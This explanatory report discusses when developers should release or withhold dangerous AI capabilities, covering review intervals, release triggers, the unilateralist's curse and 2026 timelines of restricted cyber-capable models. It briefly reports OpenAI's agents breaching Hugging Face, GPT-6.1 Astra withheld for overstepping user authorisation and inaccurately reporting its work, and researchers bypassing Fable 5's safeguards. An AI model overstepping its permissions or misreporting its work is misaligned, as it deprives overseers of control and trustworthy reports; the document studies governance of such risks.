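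The stricter test also fails more good filters. A filter that lets through 0.1% of attacks passes the easier test 74% of the time and the stricter test 58% of the time. With reviews two months apart, this adds about three weeks to the average wait. The company could instead require two consecutive passes on the easier test, which reduces the risk over twelve independent reviews to 2.6% but delays every ready system by at least one review interval.

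These calculations assume that the attacks are new each time. If testers reuse the same ones, the results are no longer independent, and every review misses any weakness that those attacks don't exploit. Engineers may also adjust the filter between reviews until it stops the attacks in the test, without making it much better at stopping others. Running more of the same tests would fix neither problem.

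### Intervals in company frameworks and laws

The frameworks and laws differ in what they repeat. Some require a new decision about a model, while others require only a new document.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months but does not tie the reports to releases, so a new model can come out between them. When it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic then reconsiders its earlier decisions to use such models internally. Since February 2026, its policy has required it to delay development or release only in certain competitive situations, although the company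 says it may also do so in others.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to a new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: researchers test the model in isolation, employees use it for practical work, and outside customers get access. A group of internal advisers may examine the decision to advance a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. Its main risk document, the Preparedness Framework, may change further, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it.

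In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods). The September 2025 version instead relies on warning thresholds, which are meant to alert the company before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company must review the safety case before an external launch.

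Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories assess a model's risks before putting it on the market and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. They reassess their whole framework at least once a year. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

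California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The state can fine developers that break their own frameworks, but the law does not require them to hold back a model if a summary is worrying.

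| Source of the rule | Interval or trigger | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models | Executives may change a release, but releases do not wait for the report |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Each move to a new stage | A model needs a review to advance |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Warning thresholds, then a review before launch | The review comes before the launch |
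| EU Code of Practice | Model report every 6 months, framework every 12 | Signatories must act if the risk is unacceptable |
| SB 53: framework | Every 12 months | None directly, but the developer must follow its framework |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | None directly |

None of these is periodic reassessment in the 2019 sense. The six-monthly updates under the Code mainly concern models already on the market. OpenAI's reviews decide whether a model advances, but they take place when someone wants to move it forward, so a withheld model could go unreviewed indefinitely.

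### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Anthropic came closer to that original sense with the measures Amodei described in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced a delay in training a future model and explained other delays that affected finished models.

| What Anthropic delayed | Until when | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | January instead of November | Enough progress on safety and security |
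| General release of new frontier models | No date | Misuse classifiers reach Anthropic's standard |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No date | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

Some press accounts mix these two delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) begins with a halt to the release but then describes a six-week delay in training, and Johnson mixes the two similarly. January is the earliest that training could start on a different model, which would be ready for release much later, and the release pause could end before or after that. A reader of either account could wrongly expect the paused models to come out in mid-January.

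Anthropic's pretraining delay combines a minimum wait with a review. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company "will extend the delay" if its progress by January is not satisfactory. The delay is mainly meant to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision.

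Mathur reports that during that time Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to the dozens who moved earlier, and training its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters. It also checks whether major changes to its training methods would make a model harder to monitor. By the time of the essay, it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number indicates effort but not how many serious flaws remain, and Anthropic has not published a number that would count as satisfactory progress.

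Scripps News reports that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, so the pause on general release began after Project Glasswing started. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei gave no date for reviewing the classifiers, and Anthropic decides when they meet its own standard. The 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor is separate from these delays.

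Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the essay came out, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. One day's trading cannot show that investors reward caution, especially as the essay also covered regulation, and rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough were circulating at the time.

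### Too many failures, and reviewers who want a pass

Regular reviews let a developer act on what it has just learned. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra to the public because it did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised or report accurately enough on its work. Under a binding release date, OpenAI would have had to release it anyway. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying there is a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting with a difficult task, which the model did better than its predecessors.

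But reviewers can also keep finding reasons to wait. Someone who passes a dangerous model will probably get the blame, while the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay may go unnoticed. If reviewers become so cautious that they fail a ready system 80% of the time, it will fail four reviews on average before it passes. At two-month intervals, that is eight months of needless delay, which costs 24 on the earlier numbers, four times the total cost of the best interval.

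Clinical trials often have a futility rule, under which researchers stop if the treatment is unlikely to succeed. A release schedule could similarly limit the number of failed reviews. After the third failure, for example, the developer would have to redesign the safeguard, publish what is still missing or announce that it does not intend to release the capability. Releasing the capability automatically after a fixed number of failures would have the same effect as setting a binding release date.

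A fixed readiness condition helps too, provided the developer keeps to it. Anthropic says it will strive not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. A developer withholding a capability should also avoid raising the standard just because the model has met it. New evidence of danger can justify a higher standard, but the developer should explain what changed.

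The other risk is that the people who decide will benefit if the model passes. Anthropic's chief executive has to consider revenue and competitors as well as safety, and its Responsible Scaling Officer works for the same company. In a clinical trial, a committee independent of the sponsor usually examines the early results. The sponsor often does not see them, so it cannot schedule an analysis for when the results happen to look good. An AI developer normally sees all its own test results and can arrange another review whenever it expects to pass.

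GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Under Anthropic's policy, neither outside reviewers nor their organisations may have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if the public report has significant redactions and the company has judged that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review, so outside review depends less on Anthropic's own judgement.

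METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, shows why that judgement matters. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, and that gap is about as long as the shortest measured lead on hacking tasks.

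Other researchers cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying they protect commercial secrets and keep other developers from learning how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same ones.

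Outside reviewers would have more influence if they reported before the decision. Anthropic currently sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, a release may have gone ahead. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finish before the board and trust review the report, and may later require this. Even then, reviewers could only advise, whereas Amodei proposes in his essay that regulators be able to block a release, or internal training and use, if they find the risk unacceptable.

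## Release when an outside event occurs

Periodic reassessment takes staff time even when nothing has changed. A developer that instead waits for an outside event does no reviews until the event occurs, but it cannot choose the release date and may get no warning of it.

### From the event to the decision

A promise to release a model after an outside event is more useful if it defines the event exactly. Suppose a company has a model that writes browser exploits, and only vetted security firms can use it. If the company promises to publish the weights "once others have caught up", its staff will have to argue about who the others are and what catching up means when they decide whether to release. The company could instead promise to publish once another developer releases the weights of a model that completes at least 90% as many of the company's exploit tasks as the company's model does,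 at no more than twice the cost per task.

The company then has to notice the event. That is easy when a rival publishes weights, because rivals advertise their releases. If a government or criminal group builds the same capability and keeps it secret, the company may learn of it only from an intelligence agency or from attacks that use it.

Verification takes longer because developers choose which benchmark scores to announce. The company, or preferably an outside institute, should run both models on the same dangerous tasks with the same tools and budget. The testers should also find out whether the other party built its model independently. A model built from the company's stolen weights is just as dangerous to the public, but it shows a security problem that the company should fix before releasing anything else.

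Finally, the company publishes the weights, moves forward by one stage, or starts a review. It should choose among these before the event, when it is under less pressure.

| Event | What the developer has to verify | Why the event may not justify release |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Both models do equally well on the dangerous tasks | The other party may keep its version private |
| A rival's release | The same, plus the price, safeguards and ease of use | The rival's version may be weaker, dearer or better guarded |
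| A leak of the developer's own weights | The leaked files match the originals | Few people may have a copy |
| A defence put in place | People have installed it and it stops the attack | Some of those at risk may still lack it |

A new defence reduces the total harm the capability can do, while the other three events only reduce the share of that harm the developer's release would add. In the earlier hypothetical example, releasing without a test result becomes better than withholding once defenders have cut the possible harm from 80 to below 50. A company could use a matching release trigger, such as 95% of a browser's users running the repaired version. If it counted published patches instead, it would release too soon, because attackers can turn a patch into an exploit before most users install it.

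### The argument for following a rival

The main argument for this kind of rule is that once others have the capability, attackers can use their version. Withholding it then prevents little harm and still denies legitimate users the benefits. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention another drawback of restriction, that it gives a few research groups disproportionate control over how a capability develops.

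The argument is weaker than it looks. If the rival's version really is equivalent and everyone can use it, legitimate users already have the benefits as well, so a second release adds as little good as harm. Let the rival's release alone bring benefits *B*₁ and expected harm *H*₁, and let both releases together bring *B*₂ and *H*₂. The second release is worth making only if

*B*₂ − *B*₁ > *H*₂ − *H*₁

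The earlier example had total benefits of 10 and total expected harm of 16. If a foreign rival releases first, hospitals and banks might be unable to use its model, so that its release yields only 4 of the 10 in benefits, while criminals use it freely and cause 15 of the 16 in harm. A second release would then add 6 in benefits and 1 in harm, and the developer should go ahead. But if the rival's model is so hard to run that both groups get only half of what they could from it, a second release would add 5 in benefits and 8 in harm, and the developer should keep withholding even though the rival has already released.

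Releasing a second model that is no more capable than the first can still greatly increase harm if the second is cheaper to use. Suppose an attempted fraud uses 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and earns $300 on average. At $12 per million tokens, the attempt costs $600 and loses money. If the second model costs $2 per million, the same attempt costs $100 and makes a profit.

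A second release can also lower the skill that attackers need. Ovadya and Whittlestone report that some researchers published code but intentionally made it difficult for non-experts to use. If another developer treated that publication as a trigger and released an easy-to-use program, non-experts would no longer face that difficulty.

### Kimi K3 and the test of equivalence

Moonshot's model Kimi K3 shows how easily a developer could misjudge a rival. Moonshot introduced it in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. It finished just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Anthropic was still limiting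 Mythos 5, the model it based Fable 5 on, to a few companies in Project Glasswing.

If Anthropic had promised to open Mythos 5 once an open-weight model came close on popular benchmarks, it would have faced pressure to do so within days. Axios's *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned at the time that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably Kimi K3 performed in real work.

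Tests of the dangerous skill itself gave a different result. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, K3 scored 32% and the older GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The benchmark's 41 tasks involve flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the most cyber-capable comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that a British test also found K3 far behind the leading models in hacking.

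By the rule of three, zero successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, well below the strongest models' 49%. A small benchmark can therefore rule out that two models are equally good at one skill, but it can't establish how they compare at hacking in general. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, gave K3's overall cyber capability a wider margin of error than other models' because the estimate came from this benchmark alone. K3 did complete a simulated network attack, so a developer withholding a model because of that ability would have had more reason to call K3 a match.

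K3 was also hard to access at first. Three days after unveiling it, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was too large for most people to run themselves. Other companies could host it once the weights were released, but they needed suitable equipment. A rival can therefore publish a model before many people can use it.

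### When the weights leak

Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days into its hosted stage. A developer can verify such a leak within minutes by comparing the leaked files with its own, but finding out how many people have copies is much harder.

Stability AI already planned to publish its model, so an official release soon after the leak only ended the hosted stage early. The choice is harder for a developer that had not planned to publish. An official release would come with instructions, working software and some assurance that the download contains no malware, so it would reach people who would never look for a stolen copy.

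A leak also puts defenders at a disadvantage, because criminals will use stolen weights and most hospitals and security companies will not. Immediately giving more vetted users access would let defenders catch up without giving the model to everyone else, so a leak is a better trigger for that step than for publication. A developer should also avoid promising to publish after a leak, since an employee who wanted the model to be public could then get it published by leaking it.

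### How often others make the same discovery

A trigger that relies on public announcements misses any replication kept secret. Governments have a similar problem when they keep a software flaw secret for their own use, because they do not know who else has found it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often someone else finds the same flaw.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it, which in practice had to happen before a fix became public. By this measure, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% (two of 57 flaws) for OpenSSL.

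In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed data on 207 exploits that a private group had built since 2002. They calculated that outsiders would find and disclose a median of 5.76% of such a stockpile within a year and 0.87% within 90 days. Over the 14 years of data, outsiders disclosed about 40%.

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different flaws. RAND's data contains flaws that a skilled group chose for use in attacks, and these may be harder to find than those that people routinely report to vendors. The studies also compare different finders. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two parties, including Google's automated testing system and an outside researcher, while Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that the public found and one private group already had.

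The choice of statistic matters too. Ablon and Bogart took the median of the yearly percentages, and the stockpile included exploits whose status was uncertain. In a separate analysis of 127 exploits with clearer records, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years before public disclosure, assuming a constant risk. That implies a yearly disclosure rate of

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

which is well within the range that Herr and colleagues found. So the two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

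Neither study could count discoveries that people kept to themselves. In The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey of Columbia University made this objection to the RAND figures, pointing out that critics of government stockpiles worry most about flaws that other states and criminals have also kept secret. Speaking to CyberScoop, Ablon acknowledged the same limit. Herr and colleagues think their own rates are probably too low, because criminals have little interest in reporting what they find.

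These percentages do not carry over to AI models, because one person with a good idea can find a flaw, whereas training a leading model takes a large computing cluster. But in both cases, others may have secretly had the capability for a while before a replication becomes public. A developer that waits for a public event would then act late, although its release could still do great harm if only a few parties had the capability.

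### The unilateralist's curse

If developers respond to one another's releases, the least cautious developer can decide for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all members care only about the common good, the group takes the step too often when each relies on their own judgement, because whoever most underestimates the harm will act. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much.

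Suppose that *n* developers each have a capability that would do more harm than good if released, and that each independently misjudges it as safe with probability *p*. All of them judge correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With five developers and a 10% error rate, this is 41%. With ten developers it is 65%.

If the other developers treat a single release as their trigger, all five versions are released in that 41% of cases. The next table compares this rule with some alternatives. In the last row, a release prompts each of the other developers to review its decision once, again with a 10% chance of error.

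| Rule that the five developers follow | Chance that all five release | Average number of harmful releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore what the others do | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Release after one other release | 41% | 2.05 |
| Release after two other releases | 8.1% | 0.74 |
| Release after three other releases | 0.9% | 0.52 |
| Hold a review after one other release | 0.02% | 0.65 |

Waiting for a second or third release therefore removes most of the extra risk, but only if those releases reflect separate judgements. If all five developers rely on the same faulty test, they make the same mistake together 10% of the time, and further confirmations don't reduce the risk. A developer that released only because its own trigger fired shouldn't count as a confirmation either. Otherwise, if one of the five follows the first release, the other three will see two releases and follow as well.

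A review avoids this chain reaction if the reviewers assess the risk afresh. But they might take the rival's release as a sign of safety, or feel pressure to match it. If that raised their error rate from 10% to 50%, the average number of harmful releases would be 1.27 instead of 0.65.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage members of a group from acting alone. But a group can also be too cautious. If all five developers had to agree before anyone released a beneficial capability, and each independently made a wrong objection 10% of the time, at least one would block the release in 41% of cases. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the principle and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. That record is a weaker guide when a developer is deciding whether to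 publish weights, because a mistake would be permanent.

### Clauses about a rival's release

Large developers have written rules for this situation, but they cover the safeguards a company requires, not the date of a particular release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

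This triggers a review, which is the safer design. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can also reject its internal advisers' recommendations. The last condition makes the rival's standard the minimum. If the rival blocks half of all attacks, a company could go from blocking 99% to blocking 60% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk could then prevent such a large reduction.

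Critics objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may drop the clause.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The current policy gives competition a larger role by making any requirement to delay a model depend on Anthropic's competitive position.

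Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended protective measures for the whole industry, and the company said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework of the same month, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta could not reduce the risk. A model that only matched one already available would not meet that description.

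### Choosing a baseline for marginal risk

All these clauses compare a release with what people can already do, and the result depends on what the developer counts as already available. If only cheap and accessible capabilities count, as Tse and colleagues suggest, then a model that its owner keeps private or guards well does not count, however capable it is.

According to TechInformed, the testers in the K3 evaluation switched off the safeguards on the closed US models, although the public versions have them on. The results therefore compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. The testers also found that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. K3 could therefore help criminals more than a stronger model that usually refuses their requests.

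Moonshot adopted its own baseline when it introduced K3.1 Pro in October. The Indian Express reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes restricted models such as Mythos 5, Moonshot could publish weights just below their level and still meet its aim, even though the public had never had anything comparable. The aim is much stricter if the frontier means the best published weights.

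Moonshot reports unverified scores of 81.0% for K3.1 Pro and 90.5% for a version trained without the security filtering. Even if these scores are accurate, they cannot show that K3.1 Pro is behind the frontier without rivals' scores on the same test. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

If the baseline moves with each release, small increases in capability can again add up to a large one. If every new model adds 5% to what attackers can do with the previous one, each increase looks acceptable, but after ten releases the total has risen by 63%. Two companies can produce this effect by using each other's latest model as the baseline.

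A developer could track the total growth in danger by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. This comparison would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular model, because one company cannot bring back the conditions of that date by withholding its own model. A large rise is a better reason for developers or governments to agree on a common limit.

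### Events that stop a release

Outside events can also halt or reverse a release. A developer might suspend hosted access after finding that criminals had used its model in an attack, or cancel plans to publish the model's weights when someone discovers a way around the safeguards.

For these reverse triggers, the developer should suspend access before verifying the report. Suppose that a week's suspension loses 2 units of benefit and would prevent 80 units of harm if a report of misuse is true. The suspension is worthwhile if the report has more than a 2.5% chance of being true (2/80). A release that brings 10 units of benefit and may cause 80 units of harm is worthwhile only if the chance of that harm is below 12.5% (10/80). The developer should therefore require much stronger evidence to resume access than to suspend it.

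OpenAI acted on a suspicion of this kind in August 2026, without waiting for proof. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and named a second event, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI wrote that these events and rapid progress in its research had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training. Both events concerned models that OpenAI had not yet released, so it could still tighten its controls over them.

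A low threshold for pausing access produces false alarms, and someone could file a false report to damage a competitor. The developer therefore needs a quick way to sort reports and a stated condition for resuming access. If access resumed automatically after a week, an unfinished investigation would have the same effect as a finding that the model was safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detecting, triaging, investigating and mitigating critical safety incidents, and reporting them to outsiders.

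A new law can also stop a release. The Indian Express reports that China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment in October. If the final rules cover published weights, a Chinese developer might have to cancel an announced release, though it could not recall weights it had already published.

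## Mixed schedules for models that can find and exploit software flaws

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a series of models that can find and exploit software flaws. Both companies gave vetted users access first and made wider release depend on safeguards. Both also had to change course because of events they had not planned for: a government order in Anthropic's case, and a break-in by the company's own agents in OpenAI's.

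### Anthropic's sequence

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was suddenly much better at exploiting software flaws than earlier models. The earlier Opus 4.6 could find and repair flaws but hardly ever exploit them. Anthropic's security researchers had it try several hundred times to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice. The company argued that the software industry needed time to prepare for Mythos Preview, as Willison (2026) noted on the day of the announcement.

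Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most of these partners could affect over 100 million people.

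| Date in 2026 | Who had access | What Anthropic held back | Stated condition for the next stage | What led to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview | Wider release | Time for software makers to prepare, with no date | Anthropic expanded the programme after several weeks' work with partners |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | General release | Safeguards both strong and precise enough | Anthropic judged its new safeguards ready |
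| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; a few Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 | Fable 5's hacking abilities | A goal of wider access to Mythos 5, with no date | The US government restricted both models |
| 12 June | Nobody, to either new model | Both models | Government approval | A new filter, and talks with the government |
| 26 June | Some US organisations, to Mythos 5 | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for everyone else | Government approval | The government lifted its controls on 30 June |
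| 1 July | The public, to Fable 5; vetted partners, to Mythos 5 | Fable 5's hacking abilities | Coordination with the government on further partners | Anthropic released a new version |
| 1 September | The public, to Fable 5.1; vetted organisations, to Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1's hacking abilities | Vetting of each organisation | Anthropic expanded its verification programme |
| 6 October | Security teams that qualify, to Mythos 5.1 and less restricted versions of other models | Mythos 5.1 for the public | Vetting of each team | Anthropic released a new version |
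| By 17 November | Vetted defenders and life scientists, to Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 for the public | Vetting of each organisation | Anthropic had paused general releases by 30 November |

On 2 June, Anthropic still lacked the safeguards it had required for general release. One week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went at the same time to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

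The explanation seems to be that Anthropic met only half of its condition. It had asked for safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to obstruct defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It then deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Giving up precision allowed it to release the model's other abilities to the public months earlier than it might otherwise have, but defenders without vetted access got little help from the model with security work.

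Since June, the main barrier between the public and Anthropic's most dangerous capabilities has been a set of filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which the company sells to ordinary customers with safeguards on, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test with them off. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. By this measure, anyone who completely defeated the public model's filters would have had a slightly better tool than the restricted model.

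mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a guide for users, explains that Fable 5.1 declines risky requests or passes them to an Opus model. Vetted users also pay much less than they did in April. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and Mythos 5.2 costs $8, a fall of 68%, which matters to a small security team as much as a place on the list does.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

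Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available, so Glasswing partners presumably still had Mythos Preview.

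Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so most of what the public knows comes from the company. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

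If those tests are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what people could already do, and the suspension prevented almost no harm. The government may not have known that on 12 June, so a short suspension while it checked could have been reasonable. But comparing Fable 5 with other models does not take long, and the public went without the model for 19 days.

Anthropic used the interval to train a filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

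Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. It has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scale has four measures: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first measure. With such a scale, a developer or government could know in advance which findings justify a suspension.

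### OpenAI's sequence

OpenAI gives vetted defenders access through a programme called Daybreak. CyberMaterial reports that in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to about 30 partners. On 10 August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions on defensive work. Daybreak Red gives people authorised to test systems by attacking them access to models trained for security research.

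Astra entered this arrangement under an existing rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines a Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

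| Date in 2026 | Who had access | What OpenAI held back | Stated condition for the next stage | What led to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI staff, to Astra under stricter controls | Release, and any Astra work that did not meet the controls | Safeguards suited to a model that might be Critical | OpenAI moved work to more secure systems |
| 10 August | Approved Daybreak Red customers, to GPT-5.6-Cyber | The same model for everyone else | Approval of each applicant | OpenAI opened it to all Red customers on 5 November |
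| 18 August | OpenAI staff, to Astra for work that met the new standard | The largest planned training run, and many other Astra tasks | Better security and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI judged its requirements met and restarted the large run on 28 August |
| 3 September | Daybreak customers and a selected group, then paying users, to GPT-6 Astra | Advanced security functions, except for a few testers | Confidence that Astra helps defenders without much risk of misuse | OpenAI planned to decide after watching the testers |
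| Later in September | Nobody outside OpenAI, to GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | Unreliable behaviour was the reason for withholding it | GPT-6 Cyber followed as a separate model |
| 5 November | Selected Red customers, to GPT-6 Cyber; all Red customers, to GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber for other Red customers | Access for all approved Red customers over the coming weeks | Time, if OpenAI kept to its plan |

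The two events behind the August pauses led to different measures. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each use before allowing it again. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI responded to Astra's test results on 7 August by pausing any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls and monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

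OpenAI estimated that monitoring, just one of the safeguards, used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new systems, so the research most likely to justify a release could resume first. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

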